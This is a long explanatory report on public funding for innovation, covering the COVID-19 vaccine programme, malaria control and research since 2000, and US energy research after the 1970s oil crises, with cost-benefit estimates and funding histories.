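The cost of unused capacity looks small compared with the damage from the pandemic. In January 2021 the pandemic was killing 300,000 people a month and reducing world GDP by about $500 billion a month, according to *Preparing for a Pandemic*. The production awards to AstraZeneca, Novavax and Sanofi came to $4.6 billion, and none of their vaccines had US authorisation by the end of March. If the government had paid in full and received nothing useful, it would have lost about as much as the world economy was losing every seven hours. Even without counting lives saved, the awards were worth making if they offered at least a 1 per cent chance of ending that economic damage a month sooner.

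That comparison overstates the contracts' potential benefit, since 300 million doses for one country could not have ended the damage worldwide. If success would have prevented only a tenth of a month's losses, the awards needed a 9 per cent chance of doing so to justify their cost. That is a higher threshold, but the government could limit its spending by cancelling the contracts and paying only for work already done.

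The team had advised rich countries to invest $100 billion or more in capacity and met "sticker shock", according to Marginal Revolution's *Preparing for a Pandemic* (2021). The team's estimates support advice its members had already given, and they depend heavily on how much damage vaccines could prevent. Vaccination did not end the pandemic as completely as governments had hoped, because the Omicron variant began to infect many vaccinated people in late 2021. But speed was worth so much more than capacity cost that the case for building early would hold even if the estimates were far off.

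### How many deaths the vaccines averted

The best-known estimate, by Watson and colleagues (2022) at Imperial College London, is that vaccines averted 19.8 million of the 31.4 million deaths that would have occurred without them in 185 countries in the year from December 2020. They fitted a model of how the virus spreads to deaths in those countries, then ran it again without vaccines. These figures are based on excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in a normal year. Using officially reported COVID-19 deaths instead gave 14.4 million averted. Lalani and colleagues cite an estimate of 1.1 million deaths averted in the United States in the first year.

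Ioannidis and colleagues (2025) estimated that vaccines averted only 2.5 million deaths worldwide between 2020 and 2024, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 4 million. They attributed 57 per cent of these to the Omicron period, which leaves about 1.1 million for roughly the year that Watson and colleagues studied. The two estimates for that year differ by a factor of about 18.

Much of the gap comes from different assumptions about what would have happened without vaccines. Watson and colleagues simulated large waves of infection and counted people who were protected indirectly because vaccination slowed the spread of the virus. Ioannidis and colleagues multiplied together the number of vaccinated people who would have been infected, the risk of death at each age, and the protection the vaccine gave. They left out indirect protection and assumed lower death rates and a less protective vaccine.

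Moderate differences in each assumption can multiply into a large gap between estimates of deaths averted. If 60 per cent of a million older people would have caught the virus, 2 per cent of those infected would have died, and the vaccine prevents 90 per cent of deaths, vaccination averts 10,800 deaths. With values of 20, 1 and 75 per cent, it averts 1,500. These values are illustrative and do not come from either study.

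The higher estimate is probably too high because its model does not account for people becoming more cautious, or governments imposing new restrictions, as deaths rise. The lower estimate is probably too low because it leaves out indirect protection and uses death rates that many epidemiologists consider too small.

Both studies measure the effect of the vaccines, which is larger than the effect of paying for them early. As a rough guide, if Operation Warp Speed brought vaccination forward by one month everywhere, it might account for a twelfth of the deaths averted in the first year. At a cost of $20 billion, that is about $12,000 per death averted on the higher estimate and $220,000 on the lower. The programme mainly supplied Americans, so its worldwide effect was surely smaller. But even if it had a tenth of that effect, the cost on the lower estimate would be $2.2 million per death averted,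 well below the roughly $10 million at which US agencies usually value preventing a death.

### The problems that received less attention

*The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) accepts that the vaccine programme succeeded but argues that the American response was too narrow. Its model for a better response is the wartime research office, which coordinated research on many problems. In 2020 officials also needed evidence on treatments, rapid tests, masks, and when to reopen schools. Gross and Sampat found no comparable body that set priorities across these questions or prevented duplication.

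Treatment research suffered from this. Many separate teams tested the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine, competing for a limited number of patients. Two FDA officials, Bugin and Woodcock (2021), found that only about 5 per cent of the groups in trials of COVID-19 treatments were in studies that were both randomised and large enough to give a clear answer. Britain ran one large, simple trial, RECOVERY, across its hospitals. By June 2020 it had shown that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third and that hydroxychloroquine did not help. The most effective antiviral pill, Pfizer's Paxlovid, reached American patients only in December 2021, a year after the first vaccines.

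Operation Warp Speed's narrow focus may have made it fast, because its managers had one product to deliver and only a handful of companies to supervise. A broader programme might also have taken up the time of the same regulators and senior officials. These are good reasons to keep the vaccine programme separate, but they do not explain why another office could not have organised treatment trials. Those trials mainly needed hospital patients and doctors, while the vaccine programme needed factories and healthy volunteers. Money was not the obstacle either, since Gross and Sampat report in an earlier paper that less than 1 per cent of federal pandemic spending went to research and development on vaccines and treatments.

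### Messenger RNA funding since 2025

The US government, which did the most to bring mRNA vaccines into use, has since cut funding for their development. In May 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services cancelled an award of about $590 million to Moderna for a bird flu vaccine. That August it announced that BARDA would wind down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., argued that mRNA vaccines protect poorly against infections of the nose and throat. He wanted to move the money to other types of vaccine, and the department had already announced a $500 million programme for vaccines made from whole, inactivated viruses.

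The protection mRNA vaccines give against COVID-19 infection fades within months, but their protection against severe illness lasts longer. Few other methods can produce a vaccine against a new virus as quickly. The 22 projects were worth more than all the direct US investment in mRNA vaccines that Lalani and colleagues found for the 35 years before the pandemic. Research grants are also under pressure. In *National Institutes of Health Funding for RNA Vaccine Research*, Chandrabhatla, Narahari and colleagues (2026) examined the NIH's active RNA vaccine grants because they feared that growing scrutiny could threaten decades of progress.

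## Delivery, and a target that adapts: malaria since 2000

The Omicron variant weakened the protection of COVID-19 vaccines within about a year, and malaria programmes have had a similar problem for decades. Mosquitoes spread the *Plasmodium* parasites that cause malaria. When a programme uses one insecticide or drug widely, the mosquitoes or parasites that survive it multiply, and the tool gradually stops working.

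Since 2000, donors have funded research on new malaria drugs, insecticides and vaccines, and have spent much more on delivering existing tools, mainly bed nets, diagnostic tests and medicines. People often treat these two surges of funding as one. Delivery can save lives within months but has to continue every year. A better tool raises the return on all later delivery, though the research to produce it can take decades.

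### The growth of the two budgets

In 2000 international donors paid less than $100 million for malaria control, according to earlier estimates by the World Health Organization (WHO). The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which pools money from many governments and foundations, started work in 2002. The United States launched the President's Malaria Initiative (PMI) in 2005. Total spending, including by the affected countries, rose from $960 million in 2005 to $2.5 billion in 2014. Varkonyi, Lenz and colleagues (2025), in *A changing global malaria response*, report that the Global Fund provided 65 per cent of donors' money between 2021 and 2023, and the United States directly provided another 28 per cent. The United States has also supplied about a third of the Global Fund's budget.

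Spending on malaria research grew from about $84 million in 1993 to $323 million in 2004, according to surveys from those years. Much of the growth came from the Gates Foundation, founded in 2000. It became a major backer of the Medicines for Malaria Venture, a non-profit drug developer set up in 1999. The venture has no laboratory and works through drug companies, which give it access to their factories and collections of molecules, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss non-profit drugmakers team up as funding shrinks*.

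Malaria research funding peaked in 2018 and fell to $603 million in 2022, its lowest in 15 years, according to Research Professional News' *WHO warns 2022 financial support for malaria R&D was lowest* (2023). Impact Global Health's *G-FINDER 2024* (2025), a survey of research funders, counted $690 million in 2023, but almost half of that year's increase came from organisations new to the survey. The shares in Wanyoike (2025), *Top funders for malaria-related research and development globally*, imply a total of about $730 million in 2024, with roughly a quarter each from the NIH, companies and the Gates Foundation. Control programmes received about $4 billion in 2023, nearly six times as much as research.

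### Cases averted in Africa

*The effect of malaria control on Plasmodium falciparum in Africa between 2000 and 2015* (Bhatt et al., 2015) gives the best-known estimate of what the delivery money achieved. *Plasmodium falciparum* is the parasite that causes most malaria deaths. The researchers used more than 27,000 local surveys in which health workers had tested people's blood for parasites, because many sick people in Africa never reach a clinic, which makes recorded cases unreliable.

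They matched each survey with the local climate and with the share of people who slept under treated nets, lived in sprayed houses or could get effective drugs. They then used a statistical model to estimate how infection changed with each of these. To estimate what would have happened without the campaign, they ran the model again with no nets, spraying or new drugs. Finally, they used models of malaria transmission to convert infections into cases of illness.

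Bhatt and colleagues found that the share of African children carrying the parasite halved between 2000 and 2015, and the rate of illness fell by 40 per cent. They estimated that the campaign had prevented 663 million cases, with a plausible range of 542 to 753 million. Nets accounted for 68 per cent of these, or about 450 million.

The model's estimate of the effect of nets may include some of the effect of better housing or rising incomes, if these improved in the same places at the same time. But randomised trials also support a large effect. In these trials, most of which took place before resistance spread, treated nets reduced deaths from all causes among young children by about 17 per cent.

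WHO's *World malaria report 2025* (2025) gives a larger total of 2.3 billion cases and 14 million deaths averted worldwide since 2000. This total is a weaker measure of what the money bought. WHO compares actual deaths with the number expected if death rates had stayed at their 2000 level, so the total also includes the effects of urbanisation, better nutrition and other changes that malaria budgets did not pay for.

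### The stall after 2015

WHO's estimates show how sharply progress slowed.

| Measure | 2000 | 2015 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases per 1,000 people at risk, world | 79.4 | 59.0 | 64.0 |
| Deaths per 100,000 people at risk, world | 28.6 | 14.9 | 13.8 |
| Cases per 1,000 people at risk, Africa | 354 | 243 | 238 |
| Deaths per 100,000 people at risk, Africa | 140 | 63 | 52 |

The worldwide malaria death rate fell by 48 per cent between 2000 and 2015, but by only 7 per cent between 2015 and 2024. In the second period, annual deaths rose from 578,000 to 610,000 and cases rose from 230 million to 282 million. WHO had set a target of cutting both the case rate and the death rate by 75 per cent between 2015 and 2025.

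Population growth explains part of the rise. WHO's figures imply that the number of people at risk grew by about 14 per cent, from 3.9 to 4.4 billion. At the 2015 case rate, that growth alone would have added about 30 million cases, more than half of the increase. Large outbreaks in Ethiopia and Madagascar together account for about half of the rise between 2023 and 2024.

Meanwhile, funding has been flat over the past decade, according to a WHO briefing on its report. It came to $3.9 billion in 2024, or 42 per cent of what WHO thinks is needed. If a budget stays the same while the population at risk grows by 14 per cent, spending per person falls by 12 per cent, even before inflation.

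The people programmes have not yet reached are often the most expensive to protect, because they live in remote areas or war zones. In 2024, 47 per cent of people at risk in sub-Saharan Africa slept under a treated net, about the same share as in 2015. But health workers now give preventive drugs each month of the rainy season to about 54 million African children, up from 170,000 in 2012. This expansion may help explain why death rates kept falling while case rates did not.

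### How the target adapts

Resistance is worse than ordinary diminishing returns because it also makes the nets people already have less effective. Suppose one mosquito in 1,000 can survive an insecticide, and these mosquitoes leave twice as many offspring as the rest. After ten generations, which can take less than a year, about half of all mosquitoes are resistant. Resistance usually spreads more slowly, because many mosquitoes never touch the insecticide and resistance can otherwise reduce their survival or reproduction. But wider use of an insecticide gives resistant mosquitoes a greater advantage, so a successful delivery programme can shorten the time its insecticide remains effective.

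Most of the three billion nets delivered so far used pyrethroids, a single class of insecticide. According to WHO, 48 of the 53 countries that reported on pyrethroid resistance between 2020 and 2024 confirmed it. The nets came from many manufacturers but shared one weakness, as the vaccine candidates against a human leukaemia virus would have. Torn netting and poor use also reduce protection, so resistance explains only part of the stall.

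Parasites adapt to drugs in the same way. Resistance to chloroquine, once the standard treatment, appeared in South-East Asia and South America in the late 1950s and reached Africa in the late 1970s. As with HIV, doctors now combine drugs, in this case fast-acting artemisinin and a slower one. These combinations still cure most infections in Africa, but WHO has confirmed partial resistance to artemisinin in Eritrea, Rwanda, Uganda and Tanzania. Some parasites have also lost the gene for the protein that the most common rapid test detects, so infected people can test negative.

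Malaria can still be reduced after the parasite adapts. Cases of *falciparum* malaria fell by nearly 90 per cent between 2015 and 2024 in the countries along the Mekong river, where resistance to artemisinin first appeared. Governments and donors responded with more money, close surveillance and changes of drug. Those countries had far less malaria than most of tropical Africa to begin with, so the same approach would be harder to carry out in Uganda.

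### The eradication campaign of 1955–1969

WHO had already tried once to fight malaria faster than resistance could spread. In 1955 its member states voted to eradicate the disease, mainly with DDT, an insecticide that wartime programmes had brought into wide use. Workers sprayed it on the inside walls of houses, where mosquitoes rest after biting.

The plan could work without killing every mosquito, because the parasite needs about 12 days to develop inside a mosquito before it can infect another person. If 90 per cent of mosquitoes survive each day, 28 per cent live for 12 days (0.9¹² ≈ 0.28). If spraying reduces daily survival to 70 per cent, only 1.4 per cent live that long. A few years of spraying could therefore interrupt transmission until the infections in people died out, after which health workers would only have to find the remaining cases.

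Scientists had found DDT-resistant mosquitoes in Greece by 1951. Advocates of the campaign used this as an argument for speed, since a short, intense effort might finish before resistance spread, and in several places it did. Between 1950 and 1978, 37 of the 143 countries with malaria eliminated it, but 27 of them were in Europe or the Americas. The campaign barely attempted elimination in most of tropical Africa, where transmission was far more intense.

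The gains elsewhere were fragile. Sri Lanka recorded 17 cases in 1963 and stopped spraying, but had more than half a million cases in 1969. The main cause was probably weak surveillance rather than resistance to DDT. By then the United States, which had paid for much of the international effort, had cut its support. WHO's member states gave up the worldwide deadline in 1969 and went back to controlling malaria where elimination looked unrealistic.

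The campaign also weakened research. Its planners believed they already had the tool they needed, so governments trained fewer malaria scientists and paid for less work on alternatives. When DDT and chloroquine began to fail, there was little to replace them. The campaign since 2000 has kept research going alongside delivery, though most of its nets have also depended on one class of insecticide.

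### New nets and new drugs

The clearest return on the recent research money is a better net. Some new nets add piperonyl butoxide (PBO), which blocks the enzymes that resistant mosquitoes use to break down pyrethroids. Others add chlorfenapyr, an existing crop insecticide that kills by a different route. Mosha and colleagues (2022) compared both types with standard nets in villages in north-western Tanzania where mosquitoes resisted pyrethroids. Two years after distribution, 45.8 per cent of children in villages with standard nets had malaria parasites, against 40.7 per cent with PBO nets and 25.6 per cent with chlorfenapyr nets.

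A programme that switches to chlorfenapyr can therefore get much more protection from roughly the same delivery work. Of the nets manufacturers shipped to sub-Saharan Africa in 2024, 84 per cent had PBO or two insecticides, up from 10 per cent in 2019. In 2024 the Gates Foundation gave $85 million to IVCC, a non-profit group that develops new insecticides with chemical companies. That is about 2 per cent of one year's spending on malaria control, so the research would pay for itself if it made all control spending 2 per cent more effective for one year, though many research projects produce nothing usable.

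New drugs are also close. A phase 3 trial of ganaplacide–lumefantrine, which contains no artemisinin, reported a cure rate of 97.4 per cent and good results against resistant parasites, according to EDCTP, a partnership of European and African countries that funds clinical trials. The standard combination cured 94.0 per cent. The new drug's more important advantage is that it kills the parasite in a different way, which gives doctors an alternative if artemisinin fails.

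### Two vaccines and one target

The first malaria vaccine took far longer. In the 1980s, scientists identified a protein that covers the parasite when it enters the body from a mosquito. Researchers at the company now called GSK and at the US Army's Walter Reed institute created RTS,S in 1987 by attaching part of this protein to a hepatitis B vaccine. In a small trial published in 1997, RTS,S protected six of seven volunteers who let infected mosquitoes bite them.

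The phase 3 trial ran from 2009 to 2014 and enrolled 15,459 infants and children in seven African countries. Among those vaccinated at five to 17 months, four doses reduced malaria cases by 36 per cent over about four years. European regulators gave a favourable opinion in 2015, but WHO wanted more evidence on safety because more vaccinated children than unvaccinated ones had developed meningitis. Pilot programmes in Ghana, Kenya and Malawi began in 2019 and found no link between the vaccine and meningitis. WHO recommended the vaccine in October 2021, 34 years after its creation.

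In the pilot areas, deaths from all causes except injury were 13 per cent lower among children of the right age for vaccination. Varkonyi and colleagues report this figure as the fall in malaria deaths, but malaria causes only some child deaths, so a 13 per cent fall in the total implies a much larger fall in deaths from malaria.

WHO recommended R21, a vaccine developed at the University of Oxford, in 2023, eight years after its first human trial. R21 uses the same part of the same protein as RTS,S, packed more densely, with a different ingredient to strengthen the immune response. In a phase 3 trial of about 4,800 children, it reduced malaria over a year by 75 per cent where the disease is seasonal and by 68 per cent elsewhere. Protection from both vaccines fades, so these one-year figures are not comparable with RTS,S results over longer periods. Early results from the RTS,S trial showed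 56 per cent protection in the first year, and no large trial has yet established which vaccine is better.

R21 was faster largely because its designers did not have to find a target. They could also copy the design of the RTS,S trials and use experienced research centres. Where malaria is common, a trial needs few children to show that a vaccine works. If 40 per cent of unvaccinated children catch malaria in a year, a one-year trial needs only about 80 children in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a vaccine that halves the risk. The equivalent HIV trial needed about 750 people in each group and took two years. Malaria trials still enrol thousands of children to check safety, but a funder can speed up testing by paying for more sites and overlapping the steps, as governments did for COVID-19 vaccines. *Why we didn't get a malaria vaccine sooner* (Dattani, Glennerster and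 Haria, 2023) argues that a promise to buy the vaccine would have made RTS,S available years earlier.

It is harder to find a better vaccine target by spending more money. The parasite has more than 5,000 genes and changes form several times in the human body. People who catch malaria repeatedly become less likely to fall seriously ill, but they can still be infected. As with HIV, researchers therefore have no clear example of complete protection to copy. A vaccine that acts before the parasite reaches the blood has to stop almost every parasite within hours, because a single infected liver cell can release thousands of new ones. Funders spent $148 million on malaria vaccine research in 2023, and dozens of candidates are in development, but both vaccines in use still rely on a protein identified four decades ago.

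### The aid cuts since 2025

In early 2025 the US government froze foreign aid and dismantled USAID, the agency that delivered nearly all of its direct malaria aid. By April, more than 40 per cent of planned net distributions and almost 30 per cent of seasonal drug campaigns were delayed or at risk, according to WHO figures that Varkonyi and colleagues cite. USAID's malaria vaccine programme closed. According to WHO, official development aid fell by 21 per cent from 2024 to 2025.

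The best-known estimates of the death toll are projections, not counts of actual deaths. According to a leaked USAID document, ending the PMI permanently would cause an estimated 71,000 to 166,000 extra deaths a year. In another model, the initiative prevents 107,000 deaths a year. Some US funding resumed through the State Department, and WHO reported in December 2025 that emergency measures had kept net and drug campaigns largely on track.

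Even the rise in deaths that WHO announced that month was not a result of the cuts, because the figures are for 2024. *Malaria deaths rose last year as funding cuts risk resurgence, WHO warns* (Galvin, 2025) nevertheless links the two. In *Statement by Peter Sands on the World Malaria Report 2025*, the head of the Global Fund predicted more cases and deaths in 2025 and a worse year in 2026 (Sands, 2025). WHO has not yet published worldwide estimates for either year.

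Burkina Faso's recorded cases fell by 32 per cent and its deaths by 44 per cent between 2024 and 2025, according to allAfrica's *Burkina Faso Records Dramatic Drop in Malaria Burden* (2026). Malawi's cases fell from about 2.4 million in the first half of 2025 to 1.8 million a year later, according to allAfrica's *Malawi Records Sharp Drop in Malaria Cases* (2026). Officials there credit nets they handed out in 2024 and 2025, which suggests that a missed distribution would also take time to have a visible effect. KBC's *Progress against malaria* reports a 34 per cent fall in Kenya since 2023, although the government has only 15 per cent of the money its malaria plan requires.

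Malaria cases have risen in Mozambique, Nigeria and Uganda. In allAfrica's *Climate Change and Funding Cuts Threaten Malaria Targets*, the head of a South African malaria laboratory attributes the rise to reduced services, but severe floods in early 2026 also increased malaria in Mozambique. The funding cuts have also made their effect harder to measure, because they led to the cancellation or delay of most planned household surveys. Countries that test fewer people also record fewer cases, even if just as many people are ill.

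### Eradication or control

In 2007 Bill and Melinda Gates called for the eradication of malaria, reviving the goal that WHO's members had set aside in 1969. In 2019 a commission organised by the medical journal *The Lancet* argued that the world could eradicate malaria by 2050 if it spent about $2 billion more each year. WHO's advisers supported the goal that year but refused to set a date. They projected that, with existing tools, Africa would still have 11 million cases a year in 2050.

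Supporters of a deadline point out that control must continue indefinitely and that every tool eventually loses its effectiveness. Success would also save money. If the world would otherwise spend $4 billion a year on control forever, ending that cost in 2050 is worth about $66 billion today at a discount rate of 3 per cent. Spending an extra $2 billion a year until then costs about $34 billion. The savings alone would justify the effort if its chance of success were slightly better than even, and counting the lives saved lowers that threshold considerably. Supporters can also cite the fall in the number of countries with malaria, from 108 in 2000 to 80 in 2024 (WHO's *World Malaria Day 2026* (2026)).

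Opponents reply that most of those countries already had little malaria. Finding the last few cases there can cost more than preventing thousands in Nigeria or the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Opponents also fear that donors will lose interest after a missed deadline, as they did in the 1960s. The advisers' projection strengthens this objection, because the chance of success by 2050 depends on tools that nobody has yet invented. A surge in delivery alone is therefore unlikely to end malaria, and a deadline would be easier to defend once researchers have a vaccine or a method of mosquito control that works in the worst-affected parts of Africa.

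For now, the choice depends on budgets. The Global Fund's grants to countries for 2026 to 2028 are on average 18 per cent smaller than before, and the head of the South African laboratory reports that elimination is no longer a funding priority. Protecting the children most at risk will probably save more lives per dollar over the next few years. But countries close to elimination still need enough money for surveillance to avoid a resurgence like Sri Lanka's.

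## What happens when the money stops: energy research after the 1970s oil crises

Cuts to research funding do their damage more slowly than donor cuts to malaria control, after which cases can rise within a season or two. Much of the loss is research that nobody ever does. US energy research is a well-documented example. Federal spending on it rose steeply after the 1973 oil embargo, peaked at the end of the decade, and had fallen by about three-quarters by the late 1990s.

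### The rise and fall of the budget

Until 1973, federal energy research was mainly about nuclear power. That October, Arab oil producers stopped selling oil to the United States, and within weeks officials were proposing a broader research programme. Congress brought the work together in a new Department of Energy in 1977, shortly before the Iranian revolution caused a second oil crisis.

The Congressional Research Service's *Renewable Energy R&D Funding History* (2018) gives the U.S. Department of Energy's spending on energy research in 2016 dollars. Spending peaked at about $8.6 billion in 1979 and fell to about $2 billion a year in the late 1990s. An economic stimulus law added a one-year spike of $13 billion in 2009. By 2018 the budget was nearly $4.5 billion, about half its 1979 level. The International Energy Agency estimates that governments worldwide now spend roughly $50 billion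 a year on energy research.

US energy funding remains unstable. In 2021 Congress set aside more than $20 billion for clean energy demonstration projects. In May 2025, under a new administration, the Department of Energy cancelled 24 awards worth $3.7 billion, and that October it cancelled several hundred other energy awards worth about $7.6 billion.

The energy research budget of the 1970s and 1980s broadly followed the price of oil. *Fueled by Crisis* (Breetz, 2012) describes three "crash programs" for alternative fuels between 1975 and 2007, each following an energy shock. Expensive oil makes the alternatives look competitive and gives voters a reason to demand action, but both effects fade when oil becomes cheap. Cheap oil also makes the alternatives more expensive to support. Suppose a substitute costs $50 a barrel and the government pays the difference between that and the price of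 oil. Imported oil cost about $37 a barrel in 1981 and $14 in 1986, so the subsidy would have risen from $13 to $36 a barrel. At 500,000 barrels a day, the yearly bill would have grown from $2.4 billion to $6.6 billion.

Oil prices only partly explain the cuts in research spending. Some of the steepest cuts came in 1982, when oil still cost more than twice as much as it would in 1986. The Reagan administration, which took office in 1981, preferred to leave energy supply to the market. When oil prices rose sharply between 2004 and 2008, research spending did not surge as it had in the 1970s.

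### Conflicting goals and reluctant buyers

The Congressional Research Service names three goals of energy research that often conflicted: a wider range of energy sources, products that could compete on price, and protection of the environment. Petrol made from coal, for example, would have reduced oil imports, but it was expensive and producing it caused pollution. The 2009 bill for a "New Manhattan Project" listed seven aims, including cheaper biofuel, safer nuclear waste and working fusion power. The House of Representatives rejected it 256 to 172 when it was offered as an amendment.

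Priorities also changed with each administration. Federal managers focused on replacing imported oil until the early 1980s, then on long-term research that companies would not pay for, and after 1992 increasingly on renewable energy and efficiency.

The other difficulty was finding buyers. Unlike the atomic bomb or the Moon rocket, an energy technology succeeds only if power companies, builders or drivers choose it, and they often have little reason to. For example, a landlord pays for better windows, but the tenant gets the lower heating bill. Vehicle research received more than two-fifths of federal money for energy efficiency, but petrol was too cheap for most drivers to care about saving it. New cars did become about twice as efficient, mainly because federal standards required it, and manufacturers could meet those standards with existing technology.

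Governments and electricity companies created the missing demand for efficient refrigerators. In the late 1970s the Department of Energy spent about $775,000 on work that showed a full-featured refrigerator could use 60 per cent less electricity. Electricity companies then paid customers to choose efficient models, and California and later the federal government set minimum efficiency standards. The average refrigerator now uses less than a third as much electricity as in 1974, even though it is larger.

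### The Synthetic Fuels Corporation

The most ambitious energy programme of the period aimed to replace imported oil with synthetic fuels. These are liquids or gases made from coal or oil shale, a rock that releases oil when heated. Congress created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation in 1980 to support plants that companies considered too risky to build alone. The law called for at least 500,000 barrels a day by 1987 and 2 million by 1992, according to *A Billion Here A Billion There* (1980). The 1992 target equalled a third of the country's oil imports in 1973.

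In *The Death of Synfuels*, published by Resources for the Future, the energy economist Hans Landsberg explained what went wrong with the synthetic fuels program. Congress planned to spend $88 billion, a sum based on rough estimates of revenue from a new tax on oil profits. A single plant making 50,000 barrels a day would cost $3.5 billion to $4.5 billion and use 7 million tons of coal a year, and nobody had ever built one. The 1987 target required ten such plants, at a total cost of $35 billion to $45 billion, and the 1992 target required forty.

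At the start of 1983 only two major plants were under construction, and the government had backed both before the Synthetic Fuels Corporation existed (Resources for the Future, *Synfuels*, 1983). Their combined design capacity was the equivalent of 32,000 barrels of oil a day, about 6 per cent of the 1987 target. The Congressional Research Service (1983) thought that even 30,000 to 60,000 barrels a day by 1987 would be a major achievement.

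Oil prices had already begun to weaken, and companies withdrew from one project after another. Congress cut the corporation's spending authority by nearly half in 1984. The following year the House voted 312 to 111 to end its funding, Time reported, and the corporation closed in April 1986. The Los Angeles Times (1990) put spending on alternative energy projects at roughly $2 billion by 1990, when the country was importing more oil than in 1973.

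The cost to taxpayers depended on the type of support. Under a price guarantee, the government paid only if a plant produced fuel, so a plant that never worked cost it nothing. Pfizer's COVID-19 contract would similarly have cost the government nothing if the vaccine had failed. A loan guarantee was riskier. The Department of Energy had guaranteed a $1.5 billion loan for the Great Plains plant in North Dakota, which turned coal into gas. The plant worked, but its owners abandoned it in 1985 because the gas cost too much, and the department had to take it over.

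Landsberg argued that the corporation should have aimed to learn about the technology instead of to produce a fixed amount of fuel. *Synthetic Fuels* describes a demonstration plant as one at or near commercial scale that shows a technology's true cost and how well it runs. One or two plants of each type could have provided that information. The Cool Water plant in California did so from 1984, when it began making electricity from coal gas with a $120 million price guarantee.

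Like the uranium plants of the Manhattan Project, synthetic fuels can be defended as insurance, in this case against another oil shock. But most of that protection comes from knowing how to build the plants, which is much cheaper than running forty of them. Managers of the early synthetic fuel programmes went from laboratory equipment to large plants without intermediate tests. General Groves had taken the same risk with the bomb, but his factories did not have to sell their product at a competitive price.

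### Why large projects outlive their case

In *The Technology Pork Barrel* (1991), Cohen and Noll studied six federal programmes to develop commercial technology, including those for synthetic fuels and solar cells. They judged that only one, NASA's work on communications satellites, had clearly met its objectives and been worth its cost.

Their explanation is political. Research grants spread small sums over many laboratories, so few voters notice if they shrink. A demonstration plant brings a lot of money to one or two districts. Politicians want visible results before the next election, so they tend to approve construction before researchers know whether the design can make a profit. Once construction starts, contractors, workers and local politicians all lose if it stops. Taxpayers would barely notice the savings, so a project can continue for years after the reasons for building it no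 longer hold.

The Clinch River reactor in Tennessee, one of their cases, fits this account. Engineers designed it to produce more nuclear fuel than it consumed. President Carter tried to cancel it, but Congress blocked him, according to Downsizing Government's *Federal Energy Failures* (2011). The reactor's estimated cost had grown from about $700 million to more than $3 billion by the time Congress stopped funding it in 1983.

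Research on magnetohydrodynamics, a way to generate electricity by passing very hot gas through a magnetic field, lasted even longer. The department spent $1.02 billion (in 1999 dollars) on this work, which produced no direct benefits. Congress provided nearly 45 per cent of the money between 1982 and 1993, although the department asked for funding only once in those years.

The Synthetic Fuels Corporation, which Congress closed within six years, is not a strong counterexample, because it had started so few plants that few people depended on it. The Great Plains plant, which employed 973 people, outlasted the corporation. The government sold the plant in 1988 to an electricity cooperative, which kept it running.

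### What the research returned

Congress later asked for a review of what the Department of Energy's research on efficiency and fossil fuels had achieved. The National Research Council's *Energy Research at DOE* (2001) compared the cost of the research with the economic savings from technologies already in use.

| Research | Federal cost, billions of 1999 dollars | Realised economic benefits, billions | Benefit per dollar |
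|---|---|---|---|
| Energy efficiency, 1978–2000 | 7.3 | about 30 | about $4 |
| Fossil fuels, 1978–1985 | 6.0 | 3.4 | $0.57 |
| Fossil fuels, 1986–2000 | 4.5 | 7.4 | $1.64 |

Fossil fuel research lost money during the surge but made money afterwards, on a smaller budget. In the first four years, 73 per cent of the fossil research budget went to making liquid and gas fuels from coal and oil shale. After 1985, managers chose more varied projects and increasingly required companies to share the costs throughout each project.

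Three projects account for nearly all the efficiency gains: electronic controls for fluorescent lights ($15 billion), window glass with a heat-reflecting coating ($8 billion) and better refrigerator compressors ($7 billion). The department spent less than $12 million on all three. The other efficiency projects in the National Research Council's sample cost about $1.55 billion and had produced only about $0.4 billion in measured savings, though some were unfinished and others had benefits the reviewers could not value. The department also spent $67 million on a project to reduce nitrogen oxides, a pollutant from coal-fired power stations. That project accounted for most of the environmental benefits, which the reviewers valued at $60 billion to $90 billion in total.

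These estimates depend on how much credit the department deserves. The reviewers assumed that each efficient product would have reached the market five years later without federal research. That assumption reduced the savings credited to coated glass from $37 billion to $8 billion. If the research brought the three products to market only one year earlier, a proportional reduction would leave about $6 billion in savings, slightly less than the cost of the whole efficiency programme.

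It is also unclear whether the surge was necessary. All three projects began in the late 1970s or 1980s, and a much smaller budget could have paid for them. But nobody knew which projects would succeed, and a larger budget let the department try more of them. The results suggest spending extra money on many small trials before committing to a few large plants.

### Solar cells and shale gas

The review appeared in 2001, too early to count two of the largest changes in energy since the 1970s. Between 1975 and the mid-1980s, the federal solar programme bought panels in batches, and each batch had to pass stricter tests than the last. This helped manufacturers make panels cheaper and more reliable when hardly anyone else was buying them. The government then cut the solar research budget by more than half.

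Other countries provided most of the later demand. Japan began to subsidise rooftop panels in 1994, and from 2000 Germany guaranteed a high price for solar electricity. Chinese companies, some of them led by scientists trained in Australia, then built huge factories. Adjusted for inflation, the price of panels fell from about $100 a watt in 1976 to less than 40 cents in 2019. Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, attribute about 60 per cent of the fall in cost between 1980 and 2012 to policies that expanded the market. The federal programme deserves credit for early progress, but for only part of the overall fall in cost.

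Shale gas development stayed in the United States but also took decades. From the late 1970s, the Department of Energy mapped the gas-bearing shales of the eastern states and tested ways to drill and fracture them. According to the National Research Council, the department spent $137 million (in 1999 dollars) on this work between 1978 and 2000, about a seventeenth of what it spent on one method of turning coal into liquid fuel. Congress also introduced a tax credit in 1980 for gas from rock where extraction was difficult.

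George Mitchell's company drilled its first well in Texas's Barnett Shale in 1981, and in the late 1990s it found a cheap way to fracture the rock using mostly water and sand. Other companies combined this with horizontal drilling. Shale's share of US gas production rose from about 2 per cent in 2000 to more than 20 per cent in 2010, and shale has since become the main source. Wang and Krupnick (2013) attribute this growth partly to federal research, along with high gas prices, existing pipelines and private ownership of mineral rights.

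Solar panels and shale gas survived the budget cuts because others kept paying for their development. Foreign governments supported solar panels, while shale gas had a persistent company, a tax credit and a product that customers already used. Both outcomes would have been hard to predict in 1982, and nobody knows how much sooner the technologies would have become cheap with steady federal support.

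### Energy prices and patents

In *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, Popp (2002) studied US patents in 11 energy technologies between 1970 and 1994 and found that inventors patented more when energy was expensive. The long-run elasticity was about 0.35, so a doubling of energy prices eventually raises these technologies' share of patents by about 27 per cent. More than half of the effect occurs within five years.

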